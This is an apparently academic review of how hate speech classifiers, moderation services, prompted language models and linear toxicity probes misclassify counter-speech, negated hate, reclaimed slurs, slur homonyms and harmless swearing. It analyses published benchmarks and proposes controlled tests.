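HateCheck allows a closer comparison of quotation and negation. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran it on three small open models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Flan-T5-XL). To test whether the definition of hate speech in the prompt affects the answers, they broke 20 published definitions into 14 elements and recombined most of these into new definitions of varying detail. They prompted the models to answer 1 or 0 and ran each condition three times.

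They reported the average error for each test across all the definitions. The table gives those errors in per cent and the balanced pair accuracies calculated from them. The hateful partners are again F3 for quoted hate, F2 for references to hate and F6 for negated hate.

| Harmless test | Llama 3 error | Mistral error | Flan-T5 error | Llama 3 pair accuracy | Mistral pair accuracy | Flan-T5 pair accuracy |
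|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F20 Counter-speech that quotes hate | 93.75 | 76.63 | 84.81 | 53 | 60 | 56 |
| F21 Counter-speech that refers to hate | 80.47 | 42.13 | 68.86 | 60 | 68 | 62 |
| F15 Negated hate | 36.95 | 8.31 | 21.95 | 80 | 95 | 84 |

The three models did about as badly on quoted hate as the 2021 detectors, whose pair accuracies ranged from 45% to 59%. They did far better than those detectors on negated hate, where the detectors all stayed close to 50%. A single shortcut, such as flagging any text that contains a hateful phrase, can't explain this difference, since both tests contain such phrases. The models seem to have accounted for the "no" in "No [group] deserves to die" but treated a quoted statement much as if the writer had made it.

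The wording of the question may be part of the problem. Melis and colleagues asked whether the text "is considered hate speech", and a text that quotes hate speech does contain some. Their definitions included an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions, but none for quotation. Gligorić and colleagues' prompt explicitly addressed quotation, and it removed most of GPT-4's errors. A similar instruction might have helped these smaller models too.

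The averages also hide differences between prompts. Melis and colleagues grouped the two counter-speech tests with negated hate, reclaimed slurs, slur homonyms and abuse of non-protected targets. Llama 3's error on this group was 47.6% without a definition and 67.2% with one that mentions implicit hate, so its 93.75% error on quoted hate may overstate how often it would err without a definition. Mistral's error on the group fell from 34.8% without a definition to 23.3% with the exception added. Melis and colleagues also used 3,901 sentences, the size of HateCheck before Röttger and colleagues removed 173, but this can't account for errors this large.

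In Wang and Song's results, newer and larger models do much better. The older results are still relevant to probes because researchers often train probes on small open models. GPT2-medium, which Lee and colleagues used for their toxicity probe, is far smaller than any of the three models in the table.

### Counter-speech in real posts

HateCheck's sentences are artificial, and the replies in Gligorić and colleagues' hate speech data were written by experts for a dataset. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) instead used posts from existing datasets. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective.

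To find out what kind of harmless text the services flagged, the researchers sorted 928 false alarms by hand, a 5% sample from two datasets. One dataset, HateXplain, consists of human-written posts, while a language model generated much of the other, ToxiGen. The researchers hid parts of each text to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. Two of them then assigned the categories, with fair but not excellent agreement (a kappa of 0.61 on a subset that both coded). Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the false alarms, depending on the service.

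That is a share of the errors, and it doesn't tell us how often the services flag counter-speech. The two figures are connected as follows:

error rate on counter-speech = overall false-alarm rate × (share of counter-speech among false alarms / share of counter-speech among harmless texts)

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services over-moderate counter-speech, and their coded examples show this happening. But they did not report what share of the harmless texts was counter-speech, so its share of the false alarms can't show that it is flagged more often than other harmless posts. If counter-speech made up 9% of the false alarms and 3% of the harmless texts, a service would flag it three times as often as harmless text in general. If it instead made up 18% of the harmless texts, the service would flag it half as often.

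The figures for negation are harder still to use. The audit classified 5% of Perspective's false alarms, 2% of Microsoft's and none of the other services' as negation. But the codebook describes this category as hate that negates something positive, which would not be a false alarm. It describes the negation category for missed hate as harmless, so the two descriptions appear to be swapped. Negated hate may also be rare in these datasets, in which case even a detector that always gets it wrong would make few such errors.

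Real counter-speech is often rude, which raises a further problem for toxicity probes. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find counter-speech in 104 hateful forums on Reddit and scored it with Perspective. On average, it scored as less toxic than the forums' hate speech but 88% more toxic than their posts without hate speech. Perspective's tendency to flag quoted hate probably inflates that figure. Still, answering a racist post with "you pathetic bigot" is toxic but isn't hate speech.

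A toxicity probe that flags an insulting reply to hate speech is correct according to its training labels. Some of HateCheck's denouncements also contain insults, including one that calls the original speaker a bigot. A researcher should therefore separate these from the civil denouncements before running F20 and F21 on a toxicity probe, because only the civil ones show clearly whether the probe reacts to the quotation.

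### What mean pooling does to a denouncement

None of these studies tested a linear probe, but the formula for mean pooling shows what one would have to do. Suppose a text has n_H hostile tokens whose scores (w·h + b) average a, and n_O other tokens whose scores average d. Then

text score = (n_H·a + n_O·d) / (n_H + n_O)

If a is positive, the probe leaves the text unflagged only when

d < −(n_H / n_O)·a

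A denouncement can do this either by changing the hostile tokens' vectors through attention, which lowers a, or by adding enough tokens with scores below zero to outweigh the hostile tokens.

A denouncement can lower the toxicity score just by outweighing the hate it quotes, even if the probe doesn't detect that the hate is quoted. Neutral text could do the same if it were long enough. To test for this, a researcher can replace the denouncement with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the score drops by the same amount, the denouncement's meaning probably made no difference.

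Some denouncements may even raise the score, since words like "disgusting" and "bigot" are common in toxic texts and a toxicity probe may well score them positively. Strong words seem to help prompted models, at least with misinformation. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made fewer errors on replies with words such as "fake" and "lying", which make the disagreement obvious. A toxicity probe could instead do worse on the replies where the disagreement is clearest.

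Negated hate is a stricter test of a mean-pooled probe, because a single "not" is unlikely to outweigh the hostile tokens in a sentence. If the tokens of "[Group] are scum" total +9, the "not" in "[Group] are not scum" would have to score below −9 to cancel them. A probe that classifies many such sentences as non-hateful while still flagging their hateful partners very likely relies on hostile tokens whose vectors reflect the negation. English word order helps those vectors reflect it, since "no" and "not" usually come before the words they negate.

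In left-to-right models, it also matters whether the denouncement comes before or after the hostile words. The activations at those words can't reflect a later denouncement, but the activation at the last token can.

The sentences "'[Group] are scum.' This is a lie." and "This is a lie: '[group] are scum.'" contain the same words in a different order. The scores below are invented, and the example uses one token per word and no punctuation except the final full stop.

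| Token | Denouncement after the quotation | Denouncement before the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| [group] | +1 | 0 |
| are | +1 | 0 |
| scum | +7 | +3 |
| This | −1 | −1 |
| is | −1 | −1 |
| a | −1 | −1 |
| lie | −2 | −1 |
| final full stop | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +3 | −2 |
| Mean | +0.38 | −0.25 |

With mean pooling, the probe flags the text when the denouncement comes after the quotation but not when the denouncement comes first. With these numbers, a last-token probe would flag neither version, and a probe that takes the maximum token score would flag both.

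In the first version, "[group] are scum" would get the same scores if the text continued "This is a fact". The two texts share their first six tokens, which total +6. The probe would clear the denouncement and still flag the endorsement only if the last two tokens totalled less than −6 with "lie" and more than −6 with "fact". In the example, "lie" and the full stop total only −3.

The lower scores in the second version are an assumption. The model may not mark the quoted words as something the writer rejects, or it may do so along a direction orthogonal to w, which the probe can't read. The word "lie" might also make the words after it look more hostile. So we can only predict, not prove mathematically, that mean-pooled probes on left-to-right models will wrongly flag more denouncements when the objection follows the quotation than when it precedes it.

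Gligorić and colleagues did not compare the two orders, and HateCheck doesn't separate them. Some of its denouncements open with the objection, as in "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting", and others end with it. An overall score on F20 or F21 could therefore hide a large difference between the orders.

A direct test would need four versions of each hateful statement, with "This is a lie" or "This is a fact" placed before or after it. If the prediction is right, a mean-pooled probe will have higher balanced pair accuracy when the added phrase comes first. The test should then be repeated on the same sentences with a probe on a model that has bidirectional attention, such as BERT. If the accuracy gap between the two positions is equally large for that probe, the direction of attention is probably not the cause.

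Another check is to give a left-to-right model the whole text twice and average the activations over only the second copy. Hostile tokens in the second copy can attend to a denouncement in the first, even if the denouncement comes after them in the original text. The researcher would also have to train the probe on doubled texts, since repetition changes the activations. If the gap between the two orders arises because hostile tokens cannot attend to later text, doubling should remove most of it.

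Access to the full text may not prevent a model from misclassifying quoted hate. Llama 3 and Mistral answered only after processing the entire text, and Flan-T5's encoder attends in both directions, so all three could use the denouncement wherever it appeared. They still misclassified at least three quarters of the sentences that quote hate.

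## Reclaimed slurs, slur homonyms and harmless swearing

A text that uses a reclaimed slur often contains no evidence that the slur is reclaimed. "Dinner with my favourite f\*gs tonight" could come from a gay man writing about his friends or from someone mocking the people at the next table. By contrast, when someone quotes hate to denounce it, the denouncement is in the text, even if a detector fails to use it.

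A detector that reacts to single words may mistake two other kinds of harmless sentence for hate speech. One kind contains a slur homonym, which is spelled like a slur but has another meaning, such as "f\*g" for a cigarette in British English. The other contains harmless swearing, which uses a rude word without attacking anyone, as in "The damn printer has broken again".

### What information each case needs

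A detector has to identify the sense of a homonym, which the neighbouring words usually reveal. For swearing, it has to determine whether the sentence attacks someone and, if so, whether it does so because of their group. For a reclaimed slur, it has to infer the speaker's group and purpose, which a short text may not reveal.

Human readers have the same difficulty. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected real sentences containing queer slang and asked 33 volunteers to annotate a sample. The volunteers' agreement with the main annotator, corrected for chance, was 0.79 on whether the slang sense applied but only 0.22 on whether the writer belonged to the group in question.

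Datasets don't always distinguish these cases. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, quote an English tweet whose author uses "tr\*nny" only when working on cars, to mean the transmission. The dataset labels this homonym as a reclaimed slur.

Homonyms should be the easier case for a probe, particularly if the word that clarifies the meaning comes first. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that Perspective gave "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity" an identity attack score 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it as hate speech. In a left-to-right model, the activation at "f\*gs" can reflect "smoking" in that sentence, but not "tobacco" in "F\*gs cost more since the tobacco tax went up", because "tobacco" comes later. A probe that flags only the second sentence may have a pooling problem,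 while one that flags both probably isn't using the word's sense.

HateCheck has only 30 homonym sentences. If a detector gets about 65% of them right, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 17 percentage points on either side, so small differences between detectors on this test mean little.

### The ceiling on accuracy from text alone

Suppose that people post the same sentence many times and a fraction p of the posts is hateful. A detector that sees only the text has no basis for treating the posts differently. If it flags all of them, its accuracy is p, and if it flags none, its accuracy is 1 − p. If it flags a random share f of them, its expected accuracy is

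f·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p)

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so the ceiling is the larger of the two, max(p, 1 − p).

Suppose 100 people post "Dinner with my favourite f\*gs tonight", of whom 80 are gay people writing about friends and 20 are mocking strangers. The hateful share p is then 0.2, so accuracy on this sentence can't exceed 80%. A detector reaches that ceiling by never flagging the sentence, but it then misses all 20 hateful posts. Its expected balanced accuracy is 50% whether or not it flags the sentence. A larger language model or a better probe would not help, because the text alone doesn't show which posts are hateful. A human moderator who saw only the text would face the same limit.

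For a collection of sentences, the ceiling is the average of the individual ceilings, weighted by how often each sentence occurs. Sentences that reveal the speaker's group and purpose can have a ceiling near 100%.

### QueerReclaimLex

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex that can be used to estimate this ceiling. They started with tweets by people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns and picked uses of slurs that looked non-derogatory but that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur in each tweet with a slot to make 109 templates, then filled the slots with eight different slurs.

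Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the sentences, two per sentence. They judged each sentence once as if its author belonged to the group the slur targets (the in-group) and once as if the author did not (the out-group). They called 15.5% of the sentences harmful with an in-group author and 82.4% with an out-group author.

At least 66.9% of the sentences must therefore change label with the author. If each sentence came equally often from in-group and out-group authors, the ceiling for those sentences would be 50%. Even with perfect accuracy on the rest, a detector that sees only the text could reach at most

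0.669 × 50% + 0.331 × 100% ≈ 67%

A rule that ignored the text and flagged every post by an out-group author would score about 83%. These figures are rough because Dorn and colleagues had 752 usable sentences for in-group authors and 641 for out-group authors. The ceiling also depends heavily on the mix of authors. If nine in ten belonged to the group, the same calculation would give a ceiling of about 93%, but a detector could reach it only by accepting many of the out-group posts that the annotators called harmful.

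The annotators' agreement was higher for in-group authorship (a kappa of 0.80) than for out-group authorship (0.60). The instructions probably explain part of this difference, so it may not mean that reclaimed uses are easy to judge once the author is known. The instructions listed eleven criteria for harm, nine of which applied only to out-group authors. Using a slur pejoratively, for example, counted as harmful only if the author was outside the group. An annotator who followed the instructions would have had few reasons to call an in-group post harmful. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 cases in which one annotator chose "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so the final dataset contains less disagreement than the original annotations.

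They tested Detoxify, Perspective and three prompted language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They reported precision P (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful sentences that a model flagged). If a fraction q of all sentences is harmful, the false-positive rate follows from these:

false-positive rate = R·q·(1 − P) / (P·(1 − q))

For the prompted models, without any information about the author, this gives approximately the following rates in per cent:

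| Model | All sentences, judged as in-group | Sentences that indicate an in-group author |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 59 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70 | 45 |
| Mistral | 38 | 28 |

The second column covers 464 sentences in which the annotators agreed that the wording, such as "us", pointed to an in-group author. Dorn and colleagues found the lowest F1 scores on these sentences, none above 0.24, and concluded that the models don't use such clues effectively. But F1 also falls when harmful sentences are rare. The recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, so probably only 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful. The false-positive rates suggest that the models did respond to the clues, although GPT-3.5 still flagged more than half of the harmless sentences. Detoxify flagged about half of them and Perspective about 18%.

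These rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts by the same people, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. This selection makes the dataset hardest for Detoxify, and probably for models that make similar mistakes.

Telling LLaMA 2 that an in-group member had written the post didn't reduce its false positives. When the prompt also contained four worked examples with explanations, its false-positive rate fell from about 70% to 21% and its recall from 90% to 78%. GPT-3.5's false-positive rate fell from about 81% to 37%, and its recall from 97% to 90%. As with quoted hate, the models could draw the relevant distinction better than their default answers suggested, but a probe on the bare text runs without the author information or the worked examples.

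Since the same templates occur with different slurs, Dorn and colleagues could also use regression to measure how much a model's score depended on the choice of slur. The slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels, but at least 19% of the variation in each prompted model's scores when the prompt included no information about the author. The same regression would work on a probe's scores.

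### Disagreement within the group

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked whether members of a group agree about reclaimed slurs at all. They selected 300 posts, 100 for each of three words and their variants (f\*g, b\*tch and n\*gga). For each word, six to nine members of the group that has reclaimed it annotated the posts. The annotators received definitions but no training. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), was low:

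| Question | f\*g | b\*tch | n\*gga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators still disagreed when they were told the author's group, so the author's identity can't be the only information missing from the text. In interviews, annotators attributed their views to where they grew up and which communities they belonged to. One trans interviewee considered f\*g a word for cisgender gay men to reclaim and did not see themselves as part of that in-group.

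The much higher agreement in QueerReclaimLex doesn't necessarily contradict this. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators detailed criteria for harm, while Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked theirs what they personally would want a moderation system to report. Annotators can agree on how to apply a set of criteria even if they disagree about whether the criteria are good.

The researchers also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's identity attack scores. For n\*gga, the score differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of annotators who would report the post if they assumed an in-group author, and by 0.14 from the share who would report it if they assumed an out-group author. Perspective scored all of these posts at 0.40 or higher. For b\*tch, the difference was slightly smaller under the in-group assumption (0.18, compared with 0.22). The comparison treats the score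 as a predicted share of annotators, which is a strong assumption, but it suggests that Perspective scores n\*gga much as if an out-group author had written it.

### The audit of moderation models

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to test four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective. They labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory by majority vote. Cohen's kappa between these labels and the models' classifications ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three words. It was highest for b\*tch, and for n\*gga it was below zero for nearly every model.

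The kappas are weak evidence for Chance and Chang's conclusion that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities, though the conclusion may be true. When Chance, Pattichis and colleagues merged the types of reclamation into one category, as the audit does, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.21 for b\*tch, 0.10 for f\*g and −0.03 for n\*gga. A majority vote among people who agree no more than chance is mostly noise, and no model can be expected to match it. We therefore can't tell from the audit how much of the low agreement on n\*gga comes from the models and how much from the labels.

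The result for WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, is clearer. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its balanced accuracy was close to 50% and the noise in the labels hardly matters. Its plain accuracy was 37%, while labelling every post "reclaimed" would have scored about 59%. However, WildGuard's designers built it to check requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted a "harmful request" verdict on a free-standing post as "derogatory". Its behaviour fits a slur-detection shortcut, but it may simply flag most posts of this kind. Confirming the shortcut would require a test with harmless posts that contain no slur.

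ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, applies a policy written in the prompt. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the prompt stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and 0.06 on derogatory ones, and its F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to a uniform drop in scores that did not help the model tell the two classes apart. But the average score fell about twice as far on reclaimed posts, so the model may also have separated the classes slightly better.

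### Training a classifier to find reclamation

MultiPRIDE is a 2026 shared task in which teams classified tweets in English, Italian and Spanish by whether an LGBTQ+ term is reclaimed. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports that nineteen teams took part. Some of the teams' systems resemble probes much more closely than the moderation models do.

HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026), in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, trained linear classifiers on the final-layer outputs of eight language models whose weights stayed fixed. These classifiers are linear probes for reclamation rather than toxicity. Their macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for reclaimed and other tweets, was between 0.69 and 0.76. Labelling every tweet as not reclaimed would score about 0.46. The final-layer outputs therefore contain some information that a linear classifier can use to identify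 reclaimed slurs.

Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues also used a frozen model but put a small neural network on top, so their system is not strictly a linear probe. Its balanced accuracy was 87% in Italian, 80% in Spanish and 63% in English, where it found only 32% of the reclaimed uses.

Neither paper compares its system with word counts on the same data. A classifier could do well by learning that certain slurs or topics go with reclamation, so we can't infer that these systems recognised a speaker's purpose. The labels also differ from HateCheck's. In one Spanish example, a man complains that marchers shouted a slur at him, and the dataset labels this as "not reclaimed". The label is correct, but the man isn't using hate speech against gay people.

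A classifier trained to recognise reclaimed slurs can also mislabel abuse as reclaimed. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, fine-tuned a system that combined each tweet with its author's profile text. It did well overall on the Italian test set, with a macro F1 of 0.85, but in an error analysis on Italian data they found that it had labelled openly hostile tweets as reclaimed. In one of these, the writer used slurs for gay men and lesbians and hoped that the coronavirus would wipe them out. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the training data may have had too few hostile examples of some slurs, or that the profile text may have outweighed the tweet, but they could not establish which.

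HB and colleagues saw a related error in the fine-tuned system they submitted, which used only the text. It classified "I'm gay and you're a f\*ggot" as reclamation, although the speaker says he is gay but uses the word as an insult. The annotators of QueerReclaimLex were also more likely to call an in-group post harmful when the slur referred to someone else. A detector that learned to treat "I'm gay" as a sign of harmlessness would pass many reclaimed-slur tests but fail on this sentence. Tests of reclaimed slurs should therefore include insults from speakers who say they belong to the targeted group.

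### Queer slang

Most queer slang terms aren't slurs, so testing a probe on them can help show whether its false alarms extend beyond a short list of words. The public version of the SLAyiNG dataset has 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and annotators judged all of them harmless. The sources for its vocabulary describe only about 15% of the terms as slurs or potentially offensive.

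Veloso and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on these sentences. The classifier that Dolma's developers use to filter their text corpus flagged 7.81%, and ToxiGen's version of HateBERT flagged 31.16%. Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but drag slang such as "throw shade" also scored high. So did "c\*nty", a compliment that contains a misogynistic slur. The researchers suspect that the classifiers reacted to the slur's usual meaning.

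SLAyiNG has no hateful sentences with the same terms, so the Dolma classifier's figure may be lower only because the classifier flags less text overall. HateBERT's many false alarms are unlikely to be a side effect of catching most hate, since the same version missed 78% of the hateful statements in Gligorić and colleagues' study.

The Dolma result is the more relevant one for toxicity probes because Dolma's developers trained their classifier on Jigsaw comments, as Lee and colleagues did with their probe. But the classifier's false-positive rate shouldn't be taken as an estimate of a probe's, because the classifier uses fastText, which averages learned vectors for words and word fragments and ignores sentence structure.

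### Why harmless swearing is easier

Most of the detectors tested with HateCheck in 2021 handled swearing well but not reclaimed slurs. One likely reason is that swear words are common in harmless text, so a classifier trained to detect hate finds them in many of its non-hateful examples and learns not to give them much weight. Dorn and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in thirteen tweets contains a swear word.

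Suppose, for example, that a difference-of-means probe is trained on data in which swearing appears in 40% of the hateful texts and 30% of the others, and slurs appear in 80% of the hateful texts and 1% of the others. If the two features have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other and to everything else, swearing adds 0.10 to a text's score and a slur adds 0.79, almost eight times as much.

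The result could be very different with toxicity labels. Suppose 60% of the toxic texts and 3% of the harmless ones contain swearing, so that swearing adds 0.57 to the probe's score. A toxicity probe could then flag "The damn printer has broken again", even though a hate speech classifier built on the same language model would not. We therefore can't assume that a toxicity probe will pass the swearing test just because the HateCheck classifiers did.

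Dorn and colleagues also mention an earlier analysis in which linear classifiers were poor at separating hate speech from profanity. That finding is compatible with the HateCheck results, because real posts often combine swearing, insults and names of groups in ways that HateCheck's short sentences do not.

A detector can also pass the swearing test with a crude rule, such as flagging a text only if it contains both a swear word and the name of a protected group. This rule would catch hateful swearing that names a group and ignore swearing about a broken printer, but it would also flag "I'm so damn proud of my gay son". A fairer test would combine swearing with group names in both hostile and friendly sentences, and include versions of each without the swear word. If a probe flags the friendly sentence only when it contains "damn", the swear word is causing the false positive.

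A perfect score on a test of harmless swearing would not show how a probe treats slurs, because a probe can give slurs a large weight and ordinary swear words almost none.

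## What linear toxicity probes respond to

Results from several research groups mostly suggest that linear probes respond to offensive words, especially when those words are the easiest cue in the training data. This evidence is limited, because some of the experiments would probably have given the same result for a probe that recognises hostility.

### A probe on GPT2-medium

Lee and colleagues built a typical toxicity probe. They trained it on 90% of their Jigsaw comments and kept the other 10%, about 56,000 comments, for validation. They ran GPT2-medium on each comment and averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens to get one vector per comment. A linear classifier trained on these vectors classified 94% of the validation comments correctly. High accuracy is easy to reach when toxic comments are rare, so how good this result is depends on their share of the data.

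Lee and colleagues then compared the probe's weight vector w with the vector e that GPT2 has for each token in its vocabulary. If we ignore a normalisation step, GPT2 predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h with each e, and a higher e·h makes the token more probable. The tokens with the highest e·w were "c\*nt", "f\*ck", "a\*\*hole", "d\*ck", "wh\*re" and "holes". "Holes" may be on the list because it is the end of a longer insult.

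### What the nearest words show

Suppose w were the sum of the vectors for a few swear words. The probe's score at each token would then be the sum of the scores that GPT2 gives those words as the next token. Its average over a comment would measure how strongly the model predicts swearing throughout. Comments with a lot of swearing would usually score high, since one swear word makes another more likely. The score would depend little on whether the writer was attacking someone or complaining about a printer.

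The list of nearest words fits this lexical reading but doesn't prove it. Hostility and swearing often occur together, so a direction that tracked hostility perfectly would probably point towards swear words too. Some tokens will always be nearest to w, even if none are close. Lee and colleagues list six of GPT2's roughly 50,000 tokens without saying how similar they are to w, so most of the vector may have little to do with swearing. Waldis and colleagues also warn that the tokens nearest to a direction don't necessarily show what the activations encode.

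The same kind of list can support opposite conclusions. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Jigsaw probes on two versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model. They had pre-trained one version on filtered web text and the other on the same text plus posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of toxic content. At each version's most accurate layer, they looked at the 50 tokens nearest to the probe's direction. About 6 of these were toxic for the first model and 11 for the second. Li and colleagues take the higher number as a sign that the second model understands toxicity better, but it could equally mean that its probe relies more on offensive words.

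Lee and colleagues also subtracted w from GPT2's last-layer activations while the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. The drop confirms that the direction affects what the model writes, but we would expect it under either reading. Subtracting w makes swear words in particular less probable, and Perspective gives lower scores to texts with fewer swear words.

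The nearest words are swear words and sexual insults, and none are racial or homophobic slurs. False alarms therefore seem more likely on harmless swearing than on reclaimed slurs. But the list can only include words that are single tokens, and GPT2 may split many slurs into several.

Lee and colleagues also searched GPT2's feed-forward networks for vectors that point in a similar direction to w. One of these vectors makes the words "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable" more probable. People often use such words in counter-speech to denounce hate. The probe's score goes up whenever the model adds this vector to an activation, which supports the earlier suspicion that some denunciations raise a toxicity score. Lee and colleagues did not measure how large this effect is in whole sentences.

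### Tracing the score through the model

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a probe's score back to the parts of the model that produce it. They trained difference-of-means probes on last-token activations from two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic sentences and held out 20%. At the layers they chose to analyse, accuracy was 90.0% for Gemma and 90.9% for Llama. They measured accuracy with a direction corrected for within-class variation but traced the uncorrected one, so these figures don't strictly apply to the direction they traced.

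To trace the probe's score, researchers replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a transcoder. A transcoder is a trained substitute that represents each network's output as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers could then calculate how much each active feature adds to the score and look up which texts activate it.

Palit and colleagues recorded which features were present in 100 prompts and used regression to predict how far the probe's score was from its threshold. In Gemma, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual distances was above 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86 at layer 10. Two features from the first layer mattered most, and each was present in about half of the prompts. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to expletives and slurs. Either one raised the predicted score by more than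 17 points, enough to move it across the threshold.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a toxicity probe depends on offensive words. A feature in the first layer can use only one attention step, so it probably captures little about how the rest of the sentence uses the word.

However, the prompts' labels alone would give a rank correlation of about 0.87 if half of the prompts were toxic, as the change of sign suggests, and the probe separated them perfectly from the rest. The features may therefore show which prompts are toxic without explaining why some toxic prompts score higher than others.

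Palit and colleagues also tested causes by switching off about 190 features that contributed to Gemma's probe score but not to its predicted next token. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the most likely next token never changed. But they switched off all of these features together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the two first-layer features.

The label "expletives and slurs" may also be too narrow. The same feature appeared in 87 of the 100 film reviews that Palit and colleagues used to study a sentiment probe, and they interpret it there as a marker of reviewers' writing style. Film reviews rarely contain slurs, so the feature must respond to other language too.

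The training data may matter even more. They came from ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with detoxified versions. Palit and colleagues argue that both versions have the same topic, so the probe can't rely on topical keywords and must detect the intent to harm. But making a sentence less toxic without changing its topic usually means removing the offensive words, as in the invented pair "This plan is f\*cking stupid" and "This plan is a bad idea". Offensive words are then the most obvious difference between the classes, and a probe can do its task easily by learning them. HateCheck's contrast pairs instead keep most of the words and change the meaning.

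Palit and colleagues also have a different goal from hate speech detection. Their opening example is a harassment report that quotes a toxic message, and they want to explain how a model represents the toxic content despite the neutral framing. A high score on the report would be correct for that purpose, but a moderation system should not remove the report because of the message it quotes.

### Toxicity information at different layers

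Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer's activations, averaged over all of each prompt's tokens, to predict the Perspective toxicity scores of about 22,000 prompts. Across six pre-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual scores peaked at 0.83 in the first third of the layers and then declined.

Information about sexually explicit language peaked in lower layers, while information about identity attacks peaked higher, at around layer 7. The probes also detected threats, which depend more on context, less accurately than general toxicity. A layer that works well for a general toxicity probe may therefore be too low for hate speech. Lee and colleagues used the last layer of GPT2-medium, which may be too high, although that model is much smaller than any of these six.

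To check their probes, Waldis and colleagues trained each one on four different splits of the data with five random seeds. They also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these did much worse, so the original probes had not just memorised the answers. They then measured how well the activations help to compress the labels, and again found the clearest patterns in the early layers.

None of these checks rules out a lexical shortcut, in which the probe responds to individual words rather than to meaning. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both, so a classifier that only counted words would also pass that check.

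Waldis and colleagues tested whether models use this information by skipping single layers of OLMo while it generated text. Skipping any one of layers 2 to 10 raised its worst-case toxicity by 2.0 points on average. The increase was as high as 16.0 points for profanity but much smaller for threats. They conclude that information about a toxic prompt helps the model avoid toxic output. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so this is weak evidence that the toxicity information specifically has this effect.

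Instruction tuning made toxicity in the prompt easier to detect from the activations, especially insults and threats. A probe on an instruction-tuned model may therefore draw on more context from the prompt than the same probe on a base model. Rewording the prompt changed the correlation by only about 0.001 across four wordings. All four asked the model to complete a text, so we can't tell from this result whether including a definition of hate speech in the prompt would change the activations in a useful way.

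### Probes for harmful instructions

Wang and colleagues make the strongest case that probes learn superficial patterns. Their probes detect harmful instructions to a chatbot, such as "How to make a bomb". A request like this can be polite and contain no slurs, so the results apply to hate speech only by analogy.

Naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short word sequences nearly matched these probes on held-out data, scoring between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. On new collections, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and the training data. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts from another new collection, so most of their errors were missed harmful prompts.

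The test most similar to HateCheck used XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the alarming words, but they did not test the same prompts without those words. If a probe also flagged "How to stop a Python process", it would be responding to something other than the word "kill", such as the form of the question.

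Wang and colleagues also tried to separate the form of a prompt from its meaning. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words with harmless ones and keep the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original prompts to between 8% and 37% on the harmless versions.

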